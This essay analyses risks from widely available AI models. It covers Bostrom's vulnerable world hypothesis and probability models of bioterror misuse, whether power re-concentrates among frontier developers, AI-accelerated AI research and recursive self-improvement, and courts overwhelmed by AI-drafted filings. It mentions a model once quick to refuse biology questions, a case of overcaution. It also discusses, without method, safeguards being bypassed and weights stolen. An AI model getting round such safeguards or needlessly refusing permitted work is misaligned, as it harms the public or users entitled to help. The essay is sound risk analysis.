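Most people who download a powerful model will use it for ordinary work, but among millions of users, a few may want to kill as many people as they can. If one of them could succeed and no defence could contain the damage, everyone else's good behaviour wouldn't prevent mass deaths.

### The urn and the easy bomb

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

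Bostrom's main example is the atom bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard couldn't have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to tell other physicists why to persuade them to stop publishing. A government could try to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would still destroy many cities.

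Bostrom says we live in a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary enormously, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves. He calls these people the apocalyptic residual. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of this condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

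An attack could be harder than wiring up a battery and still destroy civilization if it killed enough people. Suppose a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build one bulky nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom would expect civilization to fall within a few years.

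He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Small chances among many people

Suppose that N people each have the means to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a probability p of doing so in any one year. One person refrains with probability 1 − p. If they all act independently, the chance that everybody refrains is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is:

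1 − (1 − p)^N

| People with the means | p is one in a billion | p is one in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.000005% | 0.0005% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 1% | 63% |
| 1 billion | 63% | almost 100% |

While the total risk is small, it is roughly the number of holders times the risk from each one, so ten times as many holders means about ten times the risk. Even a total risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century.

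The same formula applies to the companies that decide whether to publish a model. If ten developers have a dangerous model and each has a 10% chance of releasing the weights, there is a 65% chance that at least one does, even if all ten mean well. Bostrom and others call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can act for everybody, the most optimistic member makes the decision and may well be wrong.

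In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos used nearly the same formula to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. He writes E for the number of people or groups able to end a civilization and P for each one's yearly chance of doing so. The chance that the civilization survives for y years is then (1 − P)^(E × y). Setting this to a half gives a median survival time of about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. For ten million holders, the median is 69 years if P is one in a billion and about eight months if P is one in ten million.

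Sotos puts the present value of E at about two, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how large E might become if someone discovered a sufficiently deadly genetic technique, he searched a medical database for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. About 1.5 million people had written at least one, and almost 180,000 had written five or more. He concludes that human civilization has a median survival time of decades to centuries. His formula gives that range for 180,000 people: the median is about 39 years if P is one in ten million and 390 years if P is one in a hundred million.

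Sotos also describes an earlier model, by a researcher named Cooper, that seems more hopeful. Cooper imagined ten billion people who each had a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a germ that killed half the population, and found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average. But those figures imply about a thousand attacks in the first year, and humanity would last so long only because the population would soon be too small to contain many attackers. Cooper's model also runs until extinction, while Sotos's stops when civilization ends.

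Sotos claims that letting P vary around its average would only shorten his survival times. This is right if P differs from person to person and the average is known, but wrong if nobody knows the average. Suppose there are ten million holders, and P is equally likely to be one in a billion for each of them or one in ten million for each of them. Putting the average of those two numbers into the formula gives a less than 1% chance of getting through ten years. But the chance is about 90% if the lower number is right and almost zero if the higher one is, so the correct answer is about 45%. A forecast from a single guess at P can therefore look much more certain than it should.

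### Who could do it, and who would

Real attackers don't act independently. Bostrom expects that after one nuclear attack by an individual, the idea would occur to many more people. If successful attacks average one a year and are independent, 63% of years will have at least one. If they come in waves of ten with the same average, about 10% of years will. Waves are better if a single attack would end civilization, because more years pass safely, but worse if a society can recover from one attack and not from ten at once.

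The value of p can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković complains that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and suggests that totalitarian governments and ideologies create many of its members. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel isn't evidence, but the suggestion is plausible. If it's right, a government could raise p by responding to the danger with harsh repression.

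A catastrophe also requires someone with both the wish and the ability to cause one, and people have seldom had both. States have had the most ability. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) describes Soviet work on germs that were more virulent and harder to treat, and Japan's use of plague in China during the Second World War, but finds no evidence that any state programme directly tried to make a weapon that could threaten humanity's existence. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had the wish, along with money and trained scientists. It released anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but the strain was harmless and nobody died. Two years later it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, a terrible attack but far too small to threaten civilization.

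The two did coincide in the anthrax letters of 2001. The letters killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who worked on anthrax, though he died before any trial. According to *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018), participants in a Swiss project on the subject called the letters the only large-scale misuse of biological research so far. Most thought the risk of such misuse was very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats.

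Alexander finds the record reassuring too. In Astral Codex Ten he points out that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero, and that the list leaves out people the police caught before they released anything. Most of the familiar agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread from person to person. But the median is the wrong statistic for this argument, because it would still be zero if 99 attacks killed nobody and the hundredth killed a million people.

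The record is also too short to settle the value of p. If about 180,000 people have had advanced genetic skills throughout the 25 years since the letters, that makes 4.5 million person-years without a catastrophe. Even if p were one in ten million, the chance of no catastrophe in that time would have been 64%, so this history fits both columns of the table. And if none of those people knew how to cause a catastrophe, this history is not evidence of what they would do with that knowledge.

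Airline pilots offer a rough comparison, because each can kill a hundred people by crashing a plane. Official investigators concluded that pilots had deliberately crashed airliners in Morocco in 1994, Namibia in 2013 and the French Alps in 2015. If there were about 200,000 airline pilots at any time over the thirty years from 1994, that is one case for every two million pilot-years, among people whom airlines had selected and doctors had examined. This rate is five times the higher value of p in the table. Far fewer people would presumably be willing to kill millions of strangers, but nobody knows how many fewer.

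The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), questions whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. He has not seen anyone present data showing that guns, germs, planes and hacking let them do more and more damage, though people often warn of this. That is a fair challenge to those who say the danger is already rising. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom, because he worries about a sudden discovery, such as an easy way to make an atom bomb, which no trend in earlier bombings would have predicted.

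### Materials, skill and what AI would change

Ted Taylor, who designed American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way of making a crude bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. Knowing how wasn't enough, because the bomb needed plutonium, which governments control and nobody knows an easy way to make. Nielsen (2023) retells this story in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He calls simple, immensely destructive procedures that almost nobody could prevent others from following "recipes for ruin", and he thinks many disagreements about catastrophic risk come down to whether such recipes exist. Whether they do depends partly on accidents of history. For example, a virus that would devastate one population might do little in another whose members already have some immunity.

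Nielsen doubts that humanity's survival so far is good evidence that no such recipes exist. Nature and chance have produced only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter, and people usually discover new weapons by understanding something well enough to know where to look. A capable model could speed up that search for anyone who has it.

Predictions that biology would soon be easy have been wrong before. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) quotes a 2008 article that imagined that almost anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage, and it lists the danger from home biologists as one of the field's "myths". The randomized trial with 2025 models did not find that AI turned novices into virologists.

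This affects both numbers in the formula. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 but has no laboratory, materials or skill can't make a germ and doesn't belong in N. A trained virologist may already belong there, and for that person AI can only raise p, by making an attempt more likely to succeed. If AI doubled the chance of success for 180,000 experts, it would double the risk. If it instead made ten million novices as capable as those experts, and they were no more malicious, the risk would rise more than fiftyfold. Each novice might also be more dangerous than an expert, because novices wouldn't have spent years beside colleagues who could notice that something was wrong. So the danger from wide possession depends mainly on whether a model can replace training, and much less on how many people have the file.

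### When a company keeps the weights

A provider can lower p by refusing dangerous requests and watching for customers who keep trying. Suppose it stops 99 out of every 100 users who would otherwise cause a catastrophe. With ten million users, this lowers p from one in ten million to one in a billion, and the yearly risk from 63% to 1%. But innocent users also lose help. Alexander mentions that Anthropic's Fable model used to be quick to stop helping when someone asked it a biology question, though it now handles them slightly better.

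But all of these users depend on the same safeguard. If someone finds a way round it and publishes the method, p goes back up for everybody at once. If there is a 1% chance of this each year, and the safeguard then stays broken all year, the yearly risk is about 1.6% instead of 1%. A provider can usually repair a filter much faster, so the real increase might be smaller. But a provider can't undo a theft of the weights. If thieves post them online, ten million people may have an unguarded model even though no developer decided to release one, and the risk stays high in every later year.

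Paid access also does little to stop an attacker who can use an equally good open model. Given how soon open models now follow closed ones, one company's refusals may delay an attacker by only a few months, unless the developers of open models hold back the same abilities. A provider's own staff, or a government that controls the provider, can get past safeguards that stop customers. The formula gives a tiny risk for fifty holders only if each is as unlikely to attack as an ordinary person, and that is a poor assumption for a leader who wants to seize power.

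### Whether small disasters would come first

Alexander predicts that a small attack would provoke a ban in time. He thinks voters hate paying to prepare for a disaster but will accept almost anything after the first one, as they did after the attacks of September 2001. He also expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. Somebody who would have killed one person by sending anthrax through the post would then kill two, and he expects that to be enough to bring the ban. Sotos's model excludes this possibility because he assumes that every attack succeeds completely and ignores the effect of near misses.

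He worries that progress might be too quick for this because bioterrorism is rare. There might be no attempt between the point when models double an attack's effect and the point when they multiply it by a thousand. Suppose someone makes a serious attempt once every five years on average, and models take two years to get from the first point to the second. The chance of at least one attempt in that time is about 33%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If there were one attempt a year, the chance would rise to 86%. He also expects hacking alone to alarm people enough.

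That last expectation has not held up well so far. By late November, neither the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a closed model, nor October's rush of software flaws had turned the White House against open weights. A small biological attack might not change its mind either. An attack that killed two people instead of one wouldn't stand out, and investigators would have to find out that the killer had used an open-weight model on a private machine. People can also draw the wrong lesson from minor disasters, as when they build houses on a flood plain because a dam has stopped the small floods.

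A warning must also come early enough. A ban can't recall copied weights, so the first shock has to come from a model too weak to cause the catastrophe, and governments have to act before a stronger one is released. Bostrom thinks the time between seeing a danger clearly and needing protection against it could be as short as hours or days. He also notes that both superpowers understood the danger of nuclear war for decades and still agreed to only limited disarmament. A ban on open weights would be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up nuclear weapons, but it would need China's cooperation.

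## Whether widely held control concentrates again

Re-concentration, the return of power to a few hands after a capability has spread widely, could happen without a ban or a disaster. Every downloaded copy of Kimi K3 might keep working, but developers could stop publishing their models, or the biggest spenders could get so far ahead that old copies hardly mattered. A company might also use AI to improve its own AI until it surpassed everyone else.

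### Why developers give models away

Holders of weights depend on developers to keep publishing, and a developer that does so gives away something it could sell.

Nvidia's motive, selling chips, is probably the most durable. When the company released a small open model in August 2026, Jensen Huang said, "Free AI should be great for chips", according to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*. Nvidia has also brought together eight laboratories, including Mistral and Perplexity, to build open models near the frontier. But closed models run on Nvidia's chips too, so the company could still do well if open models fell behind.

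Chinese startups publish their models' weights partly because they are short of chips. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that they struggle to serve their users and train the next model at the same time. If they publish the weights, other companies can serve the models on their own machines, and the attention helps the startups find investors and staff. American export controls on chips therefore give these startups a reason to publish, and one that got plenty of chips might lose interest in publishing.

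Earlier in 2026 Alibaba, which has a large cloud business and so more machines of its own, offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. Webster thinks this was most likely for business reasons. Alibaba went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8, but like Moonshot it now wants a share of what outside hosts earn from them. That income makes publishing easier to sustain, but the charge also gives the developer some say over who can afford to offer the model.

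Meta has changed its policy on releasing model weights more than once. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, writes that the company released its first Llama model in February 2023 and gained influence over how other developers built AI, even as rivals earned more by selling access. It later mixed open and closed releases. In April 2026 it launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. In August it released the small Muse Glimmer and said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market at the time.

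Nolan suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company in fourth place gives up little by publishing a model that few people would pay for, and doing so hurts rivals who charge for theirs. If Nolan is right, Meta might close its models again once they were the best in the world, because publishing them would then give away its main advantage.

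This makes any single developer an unreliable source of open weights, but the supply as a whole may be more reliable. Some company will always be behind the leaders, and it will have much the same reason to publish its weights. The supply would end only if the trailing companies could no longer raise the money to train a competitive model, or if a government stopped them from publishing.

### What Beijing might do

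The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have come from China, so a decision by one government could cut off much of the supply. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing, and infers that officials didn't consider K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials also see benefits in open models, which put Chinese technology into use around the world and undercut American companies' high prices. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the spread of these models to that of Huawei's telecoms equipment: a country that takes the free model may come to depend on the Chinese products sold alongside it.

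The day after Moonshot launched K3, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source. Some people took this as a commitment to open weights, but Webster points out that Xi also demanded "security and controllability" in the same speech. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* adds that the Chinese phrase for open source is vague enough for the government to drop open models without contradicting itself. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) had already warned that state support for open-weight developers might not continue.

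Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the government's mind. People in China have to pass several identity checks to get online and reach a large audience, and the best models need hardware that few individuals could buy. He finds it more plausible that officials would act after a cyberattack blamed on a Chinese model, or after someone showed that AI could help make a new pathogen. Even then, they might demand safer training data or stronger refusals instead of banning publication.

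Chinese leaders may also think they have time. If Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, the Americans should run into any new danger first, and Beijing can watch what happens before it allows the release of an equally capable model. This plan is reasonable as long as the Americans notice the danger and make it public within those six months.

In August Webster asked whether Beijing would accept an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has since come close to the first version of Mythos at building cyberattacks, and Z.ai published the weights after only a two-week delay. So hacking ability alone hasn't yet been enough to stop a release. But in the summer the research firm Trivium China discussed reports that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about export controls that could change how they release weights.

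Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts different rules for different models. It mentions that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed a model as capable as K3 to be open. Tiered rules would presumably leave small models alone and restrict the strongest. People could then keep downloading new Chinese models, but the best one they could get would stay the same. If nobody else released stronger open models, open models would fall another month behind every month.

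### Cheaper training and bigger budgets

Even without new restrictions, the companies that spend the most tend to stay ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this can happen while AI becomes cheaper for everyone. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The cost fell because chips provided more computation per dollar and better methods needed less computation.

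As training costs fall, more people can afford to train a model with a given ability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But each budget also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect, and this helps the largest spender as much as anyone.

Suppose the cost of training a model of any given quality falls tenfold every two years, and a model with some new ability would cost $100 billion to train today. A company that can spend $10 billion can train that model in two years, a group of universities with $100 million in six, and a club of enthusiasts with $1 million in ten. But by the time the universities can train it, the company's $10 billion will buy a model that would cost $10 trillion today. The universities will have gained a great deal, but the company will still have a hundred times their budget.

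Publishing the weights removes most of that wait. The club can download the model as soon as any developer releases it, without spending its million on training, but it still doesn't have the company's next model.

The lead may also grow. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. The leaders also publish less about their methods. In 2019 OpenAI described in some detail how it built GPT-2, but by 2023 it disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Most new methods now spread only when someone leaks them, discovers them independently or changes employer.

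On some tasks, further improvement stops being useful past a certain point, which helps those who are behind. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so hardly anyone needs better ones. If K3 already translates a letter as well as its owner could want, it will still do so in ten years, however good the closed models become.

Contests don't have that kind of ceiling. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small lead can bring a large reward when the reward depends only on beating an opponent, as in financial trading and law. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's use of the lawyer example to show that wide access makes people equal. If a landlord and a tenant both have superb AI lawyers but the landlord's is four months newer, the landlord may still win most of the close cases. Much of what people mean by power, including military power, is the ability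 to win contests.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that the largest developers could use their better models to find software flaws before weaker models spread to people who would exploit those flaws. Developers would lose this benefit of being ahead if everyone got the best model at the same time.

Customers may also strengthen the leaders. The NDTV article says open models cost roughly a third as much for the same capability, yet large companies' use of them has reportedly fallen because those companies pay extra for support and the best performance.

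### A private hundredfold gain

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg describes the most serious threat to his own argument, a hypothetical self-improving AI system that works on its own efficiency. He says it could theoretically get a hundred or more times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. It might then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power.

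To see how small the fraction could be, multiply each party's share of the world's computing power by the amount of useful work it gets from each chip. The result is its effective compute. If a company has a share s and is g times as efficient as everyone else, its share of all effective compute is:

s × g ÷ (s × g + 1 − s)

With 1% of the chips and a hundredfold gain, the company has 1 unit of effective compute against 0.99 for the rest of the world, which is just over half of the total. The table gives the result for other shares and gains.

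| Share of the world's chips | Twice as efficient | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 25% | 40% | 77% | 97% |

A company that already has many chips needs a much smaller gain in efficiency to match all the others combined. With a tenth of the world's computing power, it would need to be nine times as efficient as the others, but with a quarter it would need to be only three times as efficient.

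A company with half the world's effective compute would not have half the world's power, because armies, factories, laws and money would still matter. The second half of its compute would also usually achieve less than the first, because the company would do the most valuable work first. But it could run as many agents as everyone else combined, and could assign a large share of them to widening its lead.

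Zuckerberg offers two ways to keep a balance. The simpler is for several laboratories to develop self-improving AI at about the same time, so that their systems check one another. That would spread power among a few companies rather than give it to everybody. The balance would also be delicate. If five companies each had a fifth of the world's chips, a fourfold gain that one of them kept private would make it equal to the other four combined.

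Zuckerberg also wants companies to build so much computing power that they can devote most of it to people's own goals and still have enough for self-improvement to stay competitive. This works only if people get the improvements too. Suppose companies give 90% of their chips to the public's agents and 10% to a self-improving system, which then becomes a hundred times as efficient. Unless the companies share that gain with the public, the system will have about 92% of the effective compute. Zuckerberg also says that a laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind, so each company would be under pressure to give the public less.

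### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR concluded, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the change. Its best guess, again very uncertain, was that AI use accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

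The estimate relies heavily on an index of test scores that Anthropic compiles. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

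Doubling the pace of improvement is also very different from a hundredfold gain in efficiency. Anthropic's staff still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. But METR saw no clear obstacle to further progress in the following year, although it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is naive because it extends about a year of faster progress to a kind of research that no AI has yet done alone.

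On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had crossed its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this claim on the models it expected to build. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

What Anthropic withheld matters almost as much for the balance of power as what METR found. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right that publishing them would be dangerous, but his explanation implies that Anthropic has ways of speeding up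 research that it won't share.

### Whether the gap is growing

Anthropic also has better models than the ones it sells. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three were better than any public model, so the usual estimate that open models lag by four months excludes them.

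The lag in months hasn't clearly widened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. GLM-5.3 launched in August, about half a year after Anthropic had the early Mythos, and came close to it at building attacks.

But the same lag in months can cover a larger difference in ability. If the best closed models now improve twice as fast, an open model four months behind is missing as much progress as one that was eight months behind before. Open developers would also have to speed up to stay four months behind. At their old pace, they would be 10 months behind after a year and 16 after two. Commentators quoted by thezvi add that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The lag between public models could therefore hold steady while the gap between the company's models and those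 available to the public grows.

### How much copying helps

Zuckerberg says that competitors copy innovations within months. If that continues, it strongly protects against a runaway leader. Suppose a company doubles its efficiency every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition, and its rivals copy each advance after four months. The leader is then only about 1.4 times as efficient as its rivals. If progress became twice as fast, the figure would be 1.9. To stay a hundred times ahead, the leader would have to double its efficiency every 18 days.

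The protection weakens if companies can keep their methods secret for longer. If rivals needed a year to copy each advance, a company that doubled its efficiency every four and a half months would be more than six times as efficient as they were. With about 14% of the world's chips, it would match everyone else combined. So a company with many chips could become dominant without a gain as large as Zuckerberg's hundredfold one, if it kept its methods secret.

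Distillation is one of the fastest ways to catch up, and Zuckerberg defends it on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". But outsiders can't observe the answers of a model that its developer uses only internally. Distillation also transfers what a model can do without revealing how the developer trained it so cheaply. It should keep open models fairly close to the closed models on sale, but it would help much less if a company stopped selling its best model and used it to build the next one.

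Rival laboratories may be a better safeguard against that. OpenAI is also trying to build an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028, so Anthropic is unlikely to be alone for long. It is less certain that the rivals would keep checking one another. When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down together, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. They may have had good reasons, but companies that can agree on how fast to build AI might also agree on who gets to use it.

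Leaders can also let others catch up by voluntarily slowing down. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights from theft. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build a more capable one. The Tech Trenches writer objects that nobody outside the company can verify either promise. Six weeks is a sizeable part of a four-month lead, but the delay won't help holders of open weights catch up if Anthropic uses the time to make its methods harder to copy.

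Dean Ball makes a different argument, that open weights slow investment in frontier models. If a free model will match a new frontier model within four months, the frontier developer has about four months to charge a premium. Suppose training costs $10 billion and the premium brings in $2 billion a month. The developer loses $2 billion if an equal open model arrives after four months, and makes $2 billion if it arrives after six. Good open models would then lead to fewer enormous training runs and make it harder for the largest companies to get far ahead of their competitors.

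Ball works for a company that sells closed models, but his argument doesn't depend on that, and someone who fears concentrated power could welcome the effect he describes. So far that effect is hard to see. Anthropic went public in November, four months after K3 appeared. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* had said the share offering could be the biggest ever. Investors might have put in even more without open models, but they were clearly still willing to fund frontier development. If Ball is right, open developers would slow down too, because they would have fewer new models to learn from.

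## How widely held capability could overturn institutions

Even if no company pulled far ahead, widely held AI could undermine itself, because peace among its holders depends on courts, agencies and police forces that AI might overwhelm. This is a second-order risk, in which the harm comes from how institutions change in response to what AI makes possible. Second-order harm can be large. After terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, fear of flying led to about 1,600 extra road deaths over the next twelve months, according to an estimate Samuel Hammond quotes in the first part of his series for the Foundation for American Innovation.

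### Why institutions have the shape they do

Hammond starts from the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why companies exist. A company could buy every task from outside contractors, but it would have to find them, bargain with them and check their work. When these transaction costs are high, it is cheaper to hire employees and supervise them. Hammond explains much of government in the same way in the second part of the series, the Foundation for American Innovation essay on institutions.

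Suppose a factory's smoke does $50 of harm a year to each of 1,000 households, and a filter would cost $20,000 a year. The households would gain by paying for the filter together. But if it costs $40 to reach and bargain with each household, the deal costs $60,000, which is more than the $50,000 of harm, so nobody makes it. A law against the smoke is cheaper. If AI agents could do the bargaining for $1 a household, the deal would cost $21,000 and people might no longer need the law, though they would still have to stop households from leaving the bill to their neighbours.

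Institutions also depend on how easily states can monitor people. Hammond cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and the telegraph spread, partly because politicians could now monitor distant officials. When monitoring was difficult, states tended to be small and to rely on personal trust. AI makes monitoring much easier still, though Hammond isn't sure whether this will produce a bigger bureaucracy with more detailed rules or a smaller one that checks most things automatically.

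He is more confident that private organisations will use these abilities before liberal governments do. They adopt new technology faster, and constitutional rights restrain them less. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, the Fifth Amendment would still protect American suspects from having to incriminate themselves. American law also bars employers from making workers take lie-detector tests, but that law would be hard to enforce if an employer could secretly analyse a video of a worker's face.

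Hammond therefore expects liberal governments to weaken relative to everyone else. As public services fall behind, people will turn to private ones, and the government will lose more of its purpose. He thinks this puts liberal democracy on a "knife edge". The state could break up into private and local jurisdictions, or see AI as a threat to its rule and clamp down. He hopes governments will instead adopt AI themselves and give up the functions it has made obsolete.

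Institutions do depend on how hard it is to bargain and monitor, but a government can lose some of its work without collapsing. Email replaced most personal letters, for example, without causing any state to collapse. For Hammond to be right about collapse, governments would have to lose many functions at once, including essential ones such as settling disputes and keeping order.

### The narrow corridor

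Hammond takes his account of freedom from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and neither dominates the other. On a chart of state power against society's power, free countries lie in a narrow band in the middle. The state becomes a despotic Leviathan if society is too weak, and an absent Leviathan, unable to keep order or protect anyone's rights, if the state itself is too weak.

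The band is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power. A country stays inside it only if each side responds to the other's gains. For example, when workers in the new industrial cities became able to organise mass protests, democracies responded with social insurance and legal collective bargaining.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving the state far better surveillance or by giving private groups abilities that officials can't match. They call free institutions "meta-stable", which means that these institutions may recover from many small shocks but are not self-enforcing, so a large shock could overturn them.

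AI strengthens both the state and ordinary people, so the balance between them depends on which gains faster. Hammond said on *The Narrow Path*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast, that AI could give ordinary people the abilities of a CIA or Mossad agent, and that together they might overwhelm the state. He also said China is now well adapted to a world full of open models because its government controls the networks they would spread through. If so, open weights could weaken liberal states while leaving some autocracies secure.

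The danger may also come mainly from the despotic side. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and concludes that rulers shared power largely because they needed willing soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers. Automation could end that need, as Kulveit and colleagues also feared. Von Knebel doubts that wide ownership of weapons is much of a substitute for the leverage citizens would lose, since how heavily armed they are correlates little with whether their country is a democracy. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but it took NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. A model on a home computer might be as little use against a state with huge data centres. But unlike a rifle, a model can also help people organise, publish and argue in court.

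### More paperwork than anyone can read

An office that settles 1,000 cases a month and receives 900 can keep up. If AI makes applying so easy that new cases double to 1,800 a month, the backlog grows by 800 a month and reaches 9,600 in a year. Someone who applied then would wait almost ten months for the office to reach their case. The office had room for only 100 more cases a month, so any rise above about 11% would have started a backlog.

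Even if the office doubled its output to 2,000 cases a month after that first year, the backlog would shrink by only 200 cases a month and take four years to clear.

But each extra case may take less work than an old one. The table measures work in ordinary cases and assumes that the office can still handle 1,000 a month.

| Change in arrivals | Work arriving each month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|
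| None | 900 | 0 |
| Double, and each extra case takes a tenth of the usual work | 990 | 0 |
| Double, and each extra case takes the usual work | 1,800 | 9,600 |
| Double, and each extra case takes 40% more work | 2,160 | 13,920 |

This office would cope if it had a quick way to reject hopeless applications. The office would struggle much more if applicants also used AI to send more documents about each case.

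In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* was getting about five times its usual number of submissions, many written by AI, and it temporarily closed to new ones. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses this early example to introduce a harder case, the American federal courts. A court can't stop accepting lawsuits, and only Congress can create more judgeships.

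Shah and Levy examined over 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. People without lawyers accounted for about 11% of cases for two decades, then 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They filed about 23,000 lawsuits a year between 2005 and 2022, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. In 2025 they filed about 80% more, or 41,490 according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*.

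The amount of paperwork grew faster than the number of cases. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were adding 158% more entries to each court's records in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT, while the number of cases had risen 80%. By that rough comparison, each case now produces about 40% more entries (last row of the table). Each entry is a motion, a reply, an order or another item that takes up the court's time.

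Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes how a court dismissed a Minnesota man's handwritten complaint in less than a month. With help from ChatGPT and Claude, he returned three months later with a neatly typed complaint and 50 more filings. Court staff had to read and record every one before the judge dismissed the new case too and ordered that any further filings be shredded.

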